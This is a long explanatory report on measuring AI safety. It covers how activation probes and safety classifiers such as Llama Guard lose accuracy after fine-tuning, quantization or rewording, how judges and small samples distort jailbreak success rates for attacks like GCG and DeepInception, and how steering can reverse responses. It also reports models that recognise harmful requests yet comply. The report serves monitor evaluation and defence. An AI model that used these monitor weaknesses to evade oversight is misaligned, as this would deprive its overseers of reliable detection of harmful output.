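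Fernandez and colleagues remove repeats for this reason but warn that common phrases can still distort the result. They therefore tried 50 keys for each setup, chose the one that behaved best on ordinary text and checked its false alarms on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) also reports that in large tests at low target rates, earlier cutoffs produced many more false alarms than their formulas predicted. Small calibration sets also add error. When Samaraweera and Shekhar used 200 texts to set a cutoff for 5% false alarms, the actual rate on other texts ranged from 2.4% to 8.6% over 20 random splits.

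A person can also trigger the detector by asking a watermarked model to polish their writing. With γ at 0.25 and model text that is 45% green, a 1,000-token essay reaches the cutoff of 4 once the model has rewritten about 274 tokens. A positive result would correctly indicate that a model was involved, but a teacher who concluded that the student hadn't written the essay would be wrong about nearly three quarters of it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) distinguishes involvement from authorship in this way, and warns that the burden may fall more heavily on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI writing tools.

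## How do monitors respond when inputs or models change?

Monitors keep working after many routine changes, but some changes make them miss far more harmful material or raise far more false alarms. Rewording an answer can change how a text classifier labels it. Quantizing a model usually does little harm to a probe that reads the model's internal activity, but fine-tuning the model often damages the probe. In one experiment, 25 steps of training damaged a probe more than 100 or 400 steps did.

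### Text classifiers and probes

Text classifiers such as Llama Guard read prompts and answers, while a probe applies a simple formula to the monitored model's internal activity, usually

s = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations at one layer, w a list of weights learned from labelled examples and b a constant. The probe flags a prompt if s reaches a threshold T. It adds little computation, because the model calculates x anyway.

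Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, notes that text classifiers are easier to reuse across models but can't read a model's internal activity. Probes can, but each probe depends on how a particular version of a model arranges that activity. Developers use both types of monitor. For example, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring and a model-based reviewer as the next.

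Quantizing or fine-tuning a chatbot doesn't change a separate text classifier, so the classifier's score can change only if the text does. A frozen probe reads the chatbot's activations, which differ after either modification even when the text is the same.

### How a fixed threshold magnifies a shift

Suppose a probe's scores on harmless and harmful prompts follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. The table shows what happens if an update shifts every score by the same amount and the threshold stays at 2.33.

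| Shift in scores | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Average accuracy on the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 62.8% | 0.04% | 68.6% |
| 0 | 25.0% | 1.0% | 87.0% |
| +1 | 4.7% | 9.2% | 93.0% |
| +2 | 0.4% | 37.2% | 81.2% |

For a service with a million harmless prompts a day, a shift of +1 would raise false alarms from 10,000 to about 92,000, yet a tester who reported only missed cases would call this an improvement. A shift of −1 would make the probe miss most harmful prompts, and a tester who reported only false alarms would call that an improvement too.

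Average accuracy rises and then falls, even though neither error rate changes direction. The AUC, here the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, is 98.3% in every row because moving all the scores together doesn't change their order.

The same thing happens with real models. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then applied the unchanged probes and thresholds to the next public version of the model. On the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B v0.1, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% and detection from 39.6% to 79.1%, while AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. At one middle layer, the probe flagged 48.0% of safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, up from 5.3%.

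Moving from the first to the second version of Mistral 7B Instruct had the opposite effect. Detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and AUC again barely changed.

Shire and Kim made 18 such comparisons across 16 updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. Nine of those ten started from a base model, which a company would rarely deploy. Among the eight updates from one instruction-trained version to another, the rate doubled once and more than halved once.

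Updates also alter how widely the scores spread, so a uniform shift doesn't fully explain these changes. In 73% of 63 comparisons from the later half of the study, the change in the average score alone predicted the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5. Adding the change in spread raised that share to 90.5%.

Developers can correct the false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold. This brought the rate back to about 1% without new labels. In the first Mistral example, it also lowered detection to 35.1%, slightly below its original level, because the apparent improvement to 79.1% had come from the probe flagging more prompts overall, both harmful and harmless.

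### Rewording and changes of style

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six text classifiers from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. A small language model reworded chatbot answers, and the researchers kept the versions it judged to have the same meaning. The classifiers scored each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and answers below 0.5 counted as unsafe. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, so the second refusal counted as unsafe.

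In the study, the share of answers with at least one rewording that changed the label ranged from 36% to 75% among answers that a classifier had originally scored at 0.25 or below. It never exceeded 0.8% among those scored at 0.75 or above.

More rewordings give an answer more chances to be classified differently at least once, as with repeated jailbreak attempts, so these figures don't mean that the classifiers miss half of all reworded harmful answers. The groups of clearly unsafe answers also look small, since 5 changes among 14 answers would give one of the reported rates, 35.71%. Some changes may be corrections, because the classifier could have been wrong about the original answer.

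The researchers then rewrote answers in four unusual styles, including legal language and pirate talk. They also trained the classifiers to give all rewordings of an answer similar scores. The table shows the share of answers whose label changed at least once.

| Classifier | Change | Clearly unsafe answers | Clearly safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Ordinary rewording | 50.0% | 0.25% |
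| Llama Guard 3 8B | Unusual style | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, after training | Unusual style | 37.0% | 10.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | Ordinary rewording | 60.0% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | Unusual style | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, after training | Unusual style | 16.7% | 26.9% |

Unusual styles made many more safe answers look unsafe to the two classifiers than ordinary rewording did, while the effect on unsafe answers differed between the classifiers. After Pinneri and Louizos's training, label changes among safe answers in unseen styles became more common, so their conclusion that the training's benefits carry over to such styles holds only for unsafe answers in these two models.

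The benefit is clearer for ordinary rewording. The average rate of label changes fell from 44.5% to 24.7% in the larger Llama Guard and from 27.9% to 9.1% in the larger Granite Guardian. Accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled answers rose by about 2 percentage points for both models.

A low rate of label changes can also be misleading, because a classifier that labels everything safe would have a rate of zero while missing all unsafe content. Training classifiers towards the average score of each set of rewordings made label changes very rare, but it also lowered accuracy because the scores drifted towards "safe".

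Wang, Wei and colleagues, in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for malicious prompts also perform poorly on kinds of prompts they were not trained on, and that they learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness. Neither study orders its changes by strength, so neither gives a response curve.

### Frozen probes after quantization and fine-tuning

Duan trained probes for four tasks on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, froze the probes, and changed the models in twelve ways. Some changes used QLoRA, which adds LoRA weights to a model already quantized to 4 bits.

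| Change to the model | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

QLoRA looks worse than LoRA, but the QLoRA tests used only safety training, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of training data.

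Across all the updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in AUC in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. A small drop in AUC could still mean a large loss in detection. For the harmful-prompt probes, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, but detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

When Duan retrained the probes on the updated models, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. So fine-tuning had mostly preserved the information but moved it to where the original probes could no longer detect it well.

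Other work also finds that fine-tuning harms monitors more than quantization does. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), quantization changed average AUC by less than half a point in Qwen 2.5 7B. The 3B version lost more, mainly at one layer, and training either model to refuse harmful requests did more damage than quantization. The privacy probes in *NeuroFilter* (2026) worked well at 4, 8 and 16 bits but lost accuracy at most layers after instruction tuning.

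Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a much more fragile classifier. Rotating its input vectors by about one degree cut its AUC from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. They simulated this drift, and the studies of real updates rarely found anything so severe. Even so, a developer who watched only the classifier's confidence could miss such a failure.

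Shire and Kim also fine-tuned models themselves, and their probes lost a median of only about 0.009 in AUC, compared with 0.037 in Duan's LoRA tests. The studies differ in models, data and tasks, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but the token positions the probes use may contribute. Duan's probes used the last token of the prompt, whereas Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. When Shire and Kim tried the last token, one update that had slightly raised AUC with averaging lowered it by 0.048, though they had also chosen a new layer for that test.

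### The most damage after the least training

Among these studies, Shire and Kim came closest to measuring a response curve when they fine-tuned Mistral 7B v0.1 on three data sets and applied the frozen probes after 25, 100 and 400 steps. Damage was greatest after 25 steps with every data set, although they had predicted that it would never shrink as training continued.

With PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety-training examples, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times its 1% target after 25 steps, about 10 times after 100, and between 10 and 15 times after 400. With Alpaca's general instructions, the rate was only 1.6 times the target after 25 steps and 1.4 times after 100.

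The rate was on target before training, so the damage rose and then fell. A developer who tested the probe only at the end of training would underestimate how badly it worked on an early checkpoint. The model's average internal activity on harmless prompts had also moved more than twice as far after 25 steps of training on PKU-SafeRLHF as after 100, so later training seems to have undone part of the early shift.

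There was only one training run per data set, and the third data set contained some of the test prompts. There were no measurements between 0 and 25 steps, so the real peak could be earlier and higher.

### Recognising danger and acting on it

*Silent Alarm* compares what a model seems to recognise with what it then does. The researchers use the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words each layer makes available for the model to say later. They apply it at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, then take the top 100 words at every layer and count those that belong to six fixed groups. The safety group includes "illegal" and "apologize", the compliance group includes "sure" and "step", and the others cover evasion, softening, hedging and harm.

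The main score, SafetyAUC, is the chance that a random harmful prompt brings up more safety words than a random harmless prompt that only sounds alarming. The test used 313 harmful and 320 harmless prompts. The models included an "uncensored" Qwen3 4B, with its refusals removed, and SafeRL, a Qwen3 4B with extra safety training.

| Model | SafetyAUC, 16 bits | SafetyAUC, 4 bits | Harmful answers, 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
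|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 20.1% | 18.8% |
| SafeRL 4B | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 37.4% | 32.9% |
| Uncensored 4B | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 89.8% | 87.5% |

At 8 bits, SafetyAUC changed by at most 0.011 in any model. At 4 bits, it fell noticeably in Qwen3 1.7B, even though the model gave slightly fewer harmful answers. SafetyAUC rose in the uncensored model, perhaps because rounding erased part of the edit that had removed the refusals, much as it can erase unlearning. The paper's results show no refusals from this model at either 16 or 4 bits, although the paper also says that they partly returned.

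Gemma's harmful answers fell from about seven to about one at 8 bits, then rose to about seven again at 4 bits. These counts are small, and three precisions with two different rounding methods are too few to establish a response curve.

A steady internal signal does not guarantee steady behaviour. SafeRL and the ordinary Qwen3 4B have almost the same SafetyAUC, but the judge marked seven times as many answers harmful for SafeRL. Judge error may explain part of this gap, since SafeRL typically calls a request illegal and then suggests an alternative, which can look like help. But the earlier results on harmless fine-tuning suggest that a model can also detect a dangerous request and still answer it, if detection no longer triggers refusal. Some compressed models likewise kept their refusal directions while refusing much less.

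SafetyAUC can also stay almost the same when the signal weakens. In Qwen3 4B, 4-bit storage cut the average count of safety words from 442 to 364 on harmful prompts and from 72 to 55 on harmless ones. SafetyAUC hardly changed because the order of the prompts hardly changed, but a monitor with a fixed threshold could miss more harmful prompts.

The paper describes a shift of compliance words towards harmful prompts as the main weakness of quantized models. This shift occurred in all three ordinary Qwen3 models at 4 bits, but none gave more harmful answers than it did at 16 bits.

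The researchers also recalculated the lens at each precision, so their results suggest that the information survives quantization but don't show that a monitor built before quantization can still read it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy positions in the text can corrupt the lens, and describe a version that mostly discards these positions.

### How far developers trust these monitors

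Developers have a growing reason to read models' internal activity. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team expects monitors that read only outputs and written reasoning to become less effective, because more of a model's thinking may never appear in words. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

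Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

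## How can a real reversal be told from a measurement error?

A real reversal should reappear with new prompts, other judges and stronger attacks, and the model should still be able to write sensibly when it does. Many reported reversals have not been checked in all of these ways.

Chance alone often produces reversals. Suppose pruning has no effect on a model's refusals, and a tester measures them at five pruning strengths. The five results will still differ a little by chance. If every order of the results is equally likely, only 2 of the 120 possible orders rise or fall steadily, and the other 118 contain at least one reversal. With three strengths, 4 of the 6 orders do. A measured reversal is therefore weak evidence of a real one until the tester knows how large a reversal chance would produce.

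### Ten prompts and one zero

Hasan and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused most often at 20% pruning. They also attacked the model with GCG, which automatically searches for nonsense suffixes. They used the first ten requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, allowed 500 search steps for each, and labelled every answer by hand.

| Pruning | Successful attacks out of 10 | Reported p-value |
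|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | – |
| 10% | 5 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 4 | 1.00 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if pruning had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Hasan and colleagues used this threshold to conclude that 30% pruning made the model safer. They suggested that GCG is more efficient than handwritten jailbreaks and that a model therefore needs heavier pruning to resist it.

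Their 0.03 matches a z-test, which approximates the counts with a bell curve and is unreliable with so few prompts. Fisher's exact test counts the possibilities directly. The unpruned model and the 30% version together faced 20 attacks, of which four succeeded. If pruning made no difference, the chance that all four successes would fall on the unpruned model is

C(10, 4) / C(20, 4) = 210 / 4,845 ≈ 0.043

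The two-sided test also counts the opposite result, in which all four fall on the pruned model, and this doubles the p-value to about 0.09. The result is then no longer significant, even before correcting for the four comparisons in the table. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by four, which gives 0.35.

Both models received the same ten requests, so a paired test fits the design better. It uses only the four requests whose outcome changed. All four changed in the same direction, which would happen by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125.

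The drop to zero at 30% pruning may still be real. Ten more requests with the same pattern would have made a good case for it. With 8 successes in 20 on the unpruned model and none in 20 at 30% pruning, Fisher's test would have given a p-value of 0.003, or 0.013 after the correction.

The same researchers also put AdvBench requests into their jailbreak templates, making 5,720 prompts. The model refused 5,699 without pruning, 5,704 at 10% pruning, 5,706 at 20% and 5,695 at 30%. Refusals peak at 20% again, but every rate is above 99.5%, and the differences come from only 21, 16, 14 and 25 prompts that the model did not refuse. If the prompts are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 21 and 14 about 31% of the time, and one at least as large as that between 14 and 25 about 11% of the time.

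The order of the four results is better evidence than their size. Ranked from most refusals to fewest, the models are 20% pruned, 10% pruned, unpruned and 30% pruned, the same order as in the main experiment. If pruning had no effect, the orders would match about one time in 24. But both experiments used the same four versions of the model and the same templates, so the match doesn't show that other jailbreaks would produce the pattern.

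Reused templates also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The main experiment's 2,250 prompts used only ten templates. If the prompts were independent, the standard error of a difference between two refusal rates would be at most 1.5 percentage points, and the average gain of 8.5 points would clearly exceed sampling error. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, warns that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item. If they tripled here, the gain would be slightly less than two standard errors. Pairing the prompts would reduce the error, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that handle both effects.

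### When the judge's errors change

The choice of judge can change a result far more than sampling does. In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models with 50 requests each, or 150 cases per attack. The table shows the success rates of the attack, mentioned earlier, that translates requests into rarely used languages, and of DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story.

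| Judge | Rarely used languages | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-matching | 96.0% | 66.0% |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% | 0% |
| Language model with written criteria | 2.7% | 37.3% |

The translation attack ranks first of the eight attacks when phrase-matching or the classifier scores the answers, and last when the language model does. Phrase-matching is clearly wrong about answers that only translate the request back into English. These made up 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers that the researchers read. The classifier found no successes for DeepInception, so it is not simply more lenient than the language model.

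The way attempts are allotted can also change which attack appears stronger. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, with five separate searches and up to 25 answers per request. DeepInception got one answer per request and succeeded 32% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed each attack at most five answers and cut the rewriting attack to one search. DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. They did not repeat the full experiment and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. Still, a tester who allowed more attempts at some perturbation strengths than at others could easily create a reversal this way.

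Extra attempts also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. When the same researchers sent Llama 2 each unaltered request 100 times, phrase-matching marked at least one answer as successful for 100% of requests, the classifier for 80% and the language model for 50%. When the researchers read the answers informally themselves, they found about 42%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a similar problem with an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a prompt. In one comparison, the attack had the highest reported success rate of any tested, but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

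A bad judge does not necessarily create a false reversal, however. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses a standard formula for the rate that an imperfect judge reports. Applied to harmful answers, it is

judged rate = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

where θ is the true share of harmful answers, q₁ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and q₀ the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. Rearranging gives

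judged rate = (1 − q₀) + Jθ, with J = q₀ + q₁ − 1

If q₀ and q₁ stay the same at every perturbation strength, the judged curve is a shifted and flattened copy of the true one. A judge that is better than chance (J above zero) can then add a reversal only through random variation. Kaplan (2026) similarly argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a judge's blind spots cancel when it rates a model before and after a change, provided they are the same both times.

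A judge can make a reversal appear where there is none if its error rate depends on the strength of the perturbation. In this invented example, the true rate of harm is the same at every strength, and the judge always catches 90% of harmful answers.

| Noise | True harm | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Judged harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10% | 5% | 13.5% |
| Moderate | 10% | 20% | 27.0% |
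| Strong | 10% | 2% | 10.8% |

The judged curve has a large peak in the middle. This could happen if moderate noise made a model ramble about bombs without explaining anything, while strong noise made its output unrecognisable.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (judged rate + q₀ − 1) / J

At moderate noise, this gives the correct 10% if the tester uses the error rates measured at that level. With the error rates from light noise, it gives 25.9%, and the false peak remains. People therefore need to label a sample of answers at every noise level. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to estimate the error rates from such a sample and include its uncertainty in the confidence interval.

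Fiedler had judges mark two models' exam answers and corrected the scores using the same error rates for both models. In one case, this made the truly more accurate model appear confidently worse. On the biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Those judges were marking answers as correct or incorrect, but the same problem could arise with pruning, because two pruning strengths produce two different models and one may be harder for a safety judge to assess.

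Adding another judge helps expose measurement error. *MultiBreak* (2026), a test that spreads harmful requests over several turns of conversation, found that two recent judges' attack success rates for the same models differed by about 30%. But judges that agree can still be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on several kinds of request yet consistently disagreed with the human labels.

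### Gibberish counted as refusal

In their tests of randomly altered prompts, Vega and colleagues used a judge with only two labels, one for answers that comply and one for all others. A garbled answer does not comply, so it gets the same label as a refusal.

This probably misled the numbers for Qwen 2 7B. At 8 bits, this model leaned further towards lower safety than any other they tested, though every change was within 5%. At 4 bits it seemed to become safer than the original, while five other models became noticeably less safe. Plotted against the number of bits, that looks like a reversal. When the researchers read the answers, they concluded that the 4-bit version might simply be writing worse ones. (The two versions do not lie on one scale anyway, because the 8-bit version also rounds activations.)

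A tester can separate the two explanations by splitting the harm rate:

harmful answers = share of answers that are coherent × share of coherent answers that are harmful

The invented model from the beginning gave 24 harmful answers out of 100 at 20% pruning and 5 at 40%. If 96 of its answers were coherent at 20% pruning and only 20 at 40%, then 25% of the coherent answers would be harmful in both cases, and the model's refusals would not have recovered. If 95 answers were coherent at 40% pruning, only about 5% of them would be harmful, and the recovery would be real.

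The split between coherent and incoherent answers isn't perfect, because a damaged model may still be able to write a one-line refusal when it can no longer write a long set of instructions. The coherent answers would then include too many refusals. Testing the model on harmless tasks that need similarly long answers would show whether it can still write at that length.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) shows how an experiment can include this check. The researchers pruned models, counted refusals by their wording, and had another model score the coherence of the output from 0 to 1. They scored answers to trivia questions as well as harmful answers. Some pruned models refused almost everything, so they also supplied the start of an answer to test whether a model had lost an ability or was only refusing to use it.

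How a study classifies poor answers determines which part of a curve those answers can distort. Hasan and colleagues counted incomplete answers as successful jailbreaks, so gibberish could have contributed to the fall in refusals at 30% pruning, but not to the rise before it. Reporting incomplete answers separately from fully harmful ones would show how much they contributed to the fall.

### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

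A model can also look safer because the attack got worse. Researchers learned this from image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing pixels slightly, for example to make them misread a road sign. Strong attacks use the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. They take a small step in the direction that increases the error most, recalculate the gradient and repeat.

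Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless for guiding an attack but doesn't remove the images that fool the model. Rounding can do this by accident. A tiny change to a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its improved attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

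One of the warning signs they list is an attack whose success does not grow with the size of the change it may make. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned this into a rule for testers: if success ever falls as the permitted change grows, the attack is probably flawed. The reason is that the true risk at a limit ε is a maximum,

A(ε) = max success(δ), over all changes δ no larger than ε

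An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 16 units can still choose a change of 8. Raising the limit only adds options, so it can't lower the attacker's highest achievable success rate. If the measured success rate falls as the limit rises, the search has missed an attack that exists.

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an example that passes this check. As the limit on perturbation size doubled from 8 to 16, 32 and 64 units on a 255-unit scale, the classifier's accuracy fell from 44.83% to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12%.

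This rule applies when the attacker can choose any change up to a limit. Most of the perturbations discussed here have a fixed strength, so a reversal in their results isn't necessarily an error. For example, a person who has only the 30% pruned version of a model can't attack the 20% version. The same distinction applies to the adversarially trained Zephyr model, which resisted random suffixes of 50 characters much better than suffixes of 5. Both results can be right for those exact lengths, but an attacker allowed up to 50 characters could use 5, so the risk at that limit is at least the 70.5% measured with 5.

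Gradient masking is a concern for language models because GCG also follows gradients. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports that image networks with weights rounded to two values sometimes seemed to resist attacks better than full-precision ones, but the advantage wasn't real. Someone who attacks a quantized chatbot with GCG could similarly mistake gradient masking for robustness.

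Gradient masking could also explain the zero at 30% pruning. The pruned model may have been just as vulnerable, but GCG failed to find the suffixes in 500 steps. A simple check would be to try the suffixes that worked on the other four versions. Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps, which should make no difference if the search has finished, and trying attacks that use no gradients. If those do better than the gradient-based attack, masking is the likely cause. This problem does not affect the peak at 20% in the main experiment, because the researchers wrote those jailbreak templates in advance and used the same ones on every version.

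When a defence adds random noise, the tester should also fix the noise to a single known value and attack again. If the attack still fails, it is probably not working properly, and its failure is weak evidence about how much protection the randomness gives.

### A protocol for testing a reversal

Kaplan offers a useful model for such a test, although he was measuring how far fine-tuning shifts a model's behaviour, not looking for reversals. A tester who suspects a reversal could combine his methods with the checks above:

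1. Explore first, then write down the predicted reversal, including the range of strengths where it should appear, and test it on new prompts. Kaplan's exploratory run covered seven kinds of behaviour. He chose the two with the clearest shifts, wrote new questions for them and reported only the results from those.
2. Measure at zero and at least five other strengths on a single scale, continuing until the model visibly breaks down. Keep all other settings fixed, including whether the model reasons before it answers. One of Kaplan's models, trained on medical advice, showed no shift in its answers until 90% of that advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.
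3. Repeat each strength with several random seeds, drawing new noise, new sample text for compression or a new order of training examples. Identical fine-tuning runs can give different results, so one run per strength is not enough. Compare the unaltered model with itself as well, to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed.
4. Use the same requests and the same number of attempts at every strength, and analyse the change in each request. When calculating uncertainty, resample whole requests together with all their rewordings. Without pairing, it takes about 250 requests per strength to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harm from 25% to 15%. Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the model, not the judge, so extra questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.
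5. Score the saved answers with two different judges, and have people label a random sample at every strength, including answers that both judges passed. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports results from several judges because their verdicts on individual answers were only moderately correlated.
6. Count the coherent answers, and test the model on harmless requests and ordinary tasks.
7. If an attack is involved, confirm that it works on an unprotected model, run it for longer, and replay prompts that succeeded at other strengths.

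The last step is to test whether a curve without a reversal could explain the results. The tester first fits the closest curve that never falls, averaging neighbouring results wherever they are out of order. An unrestricted curve, which passes through every result, will always fit at least as well. To check whether its better fit could be due to chance, the tester simulates many sets of results from the never-falling curve and counts how often the unrestricted curve fits better by at least as much as it did with the real data. If this is rare, the tester rejects the never-falling curve and repeats the test with a curve that never rises, which must also be rejected.

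In the AdvBench results of Hasan and colleagues, the numbers of prompts not refused as pruning increased were 21, 16, 14 and 25. The closest never-falling curve replaces the first three with their average, giving 17, 17, 17 and 25. By a standard approximation that treats the prompts as independent, chance would produce a misfit this large about 44% of the time. The closest never-rising curve is 21 followed by three values of 18.3, and chance would produce its misfit about 16% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with harm that only rises with pruning or harm that only falls.

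A result like this does not rule out a reversal either. When Kaplan detects no change, he reports how large a change could have gone undetected, and a tester can likewise report how high a peak could have been missed.

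## Why do responses reverse?

No single cause explains all the reversals. In the best understood case, a growing perturbation moves a model from refusing to complying and then to writing gibberish, so harm rises and then falls even though refusals never recover. Other reversals probably happen because one mechanism fails before another, or because developers trained a defence at only one strength. Averaging across models or groups of prompts can also produce a reversal that none of them shows individually. In several cases, including the pruning peak, the experiments don't settle the cause.

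### A theorem about steering

Steering has the clearest theory of why responses reverse. The developer adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activations. A common way to find v is to run the model on texts that show some trait, such as cheerfulness, and on texts that don't. The developer then subtracts the average activations on the second set from the average on the first.

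Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved what happens to the probability of each possible next token as α grows. Their proof covers a simplified language model with no attention layers. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, then multiplies that list by a table of weights to give every token a score. They make three main assumptions:

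- Every token belongs to exactly one concept, and a text contains tokens from only one concept.
- A token is more likely after a text from its own concept, as a lowercase "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG". Nothing else about the text matters.
- Training has worked perfectly, so the model reproduces the probabilities in its data.

The researchers acknowledge that the first assumption is unrealistic, since real texts mix concepts.

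Under these assumptions, as α increases from large negative to large positive values, the probability of almost every token rises to a single peak and then falls. The exceptions are the tokens that steering favours most, which keep rising, and those it favours least, which keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it. Their peak can be at a negative α, in which case increasing α from zero only lowers their probability. The total probability of the target concept keeps rising, even while most of its individual tokens peak and decline.

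The proof rests on a short calculation. A language model turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling them to add up to 1. In the simplified model, steering adds αM to a token's score, where M is the token's average log-probability in the texts with the trait minus its average in the texts without it. If the token starts with probability pᵢ, its new probability is

Pᵢ(α) = pᵢ exp(αMᵢ) / Σ pⱼ exp(αMⱼ)

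and the slope of this curve is

dPᵢ/dα = Pᵢ × (Mᵢ − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its own M is above the average and loses it once the average has overtaken it. The average itself only rises, because steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with a high M. (Its slope is the variance of M, which can't be negative.) A token can therefore switch from gaining to losing once, and never back.

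### Refusal, compliance and gibberish

The same formula can illustrate what might happen to whole answers. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request in one of three ways: it refuses (starting probability 0.95, M = 0), complies (0.0499, M = 1), or writes gibberish (0.0001, M = 2). These numbers are invented.

| Strength (α) | Refusal | Compliance | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0.01% |
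| 2 | 71.7% | 27.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 23.9% | 68.6% | 7.5% |
| 4.6 | 13.8% | 71.9% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 53.9% | 43.6% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 14.3% | 85.6% |

Compliance peaks near α = 4.6, where refusal and gibberish are equally likely and the average M is exactly 1. By α = 8, compliance has fallen back to 14%, but the model almost never refuses and most of its responses are gibberish. If a judge counted gibberish as refusal, the measured refusal rate would fall from 95% to 28% and then rise to 86%.

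The reversal depends on the third outcome. If refusal and compliance were the only outcomes, the average M would lie between 0 and 1, so compliance would always be above average and rise towards 100%.

### How well real models fit

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million weights to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered the models towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics, and tracked eight of the tokens that were most likely at a very high steering strength. As the strength increased, the probabilities of most of these tokens rose to a single peak and then fell, while a few kept rising. This supports the theorem for tokens that strong steering makes most likely, but provides little evidence about the rest of the vocabulary.

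The prediction was less accurate for whole concepts. The researchers sampled 32 continuations of each of twelve prompts and asked a judge model whether the concept was present. They describe the predicted S-shaped rise as "more often true than false". In one exception, the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again as they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, because the judge mistakenly counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil at low steering strengths. Stricter instructions to the judge removed most of the early spike.

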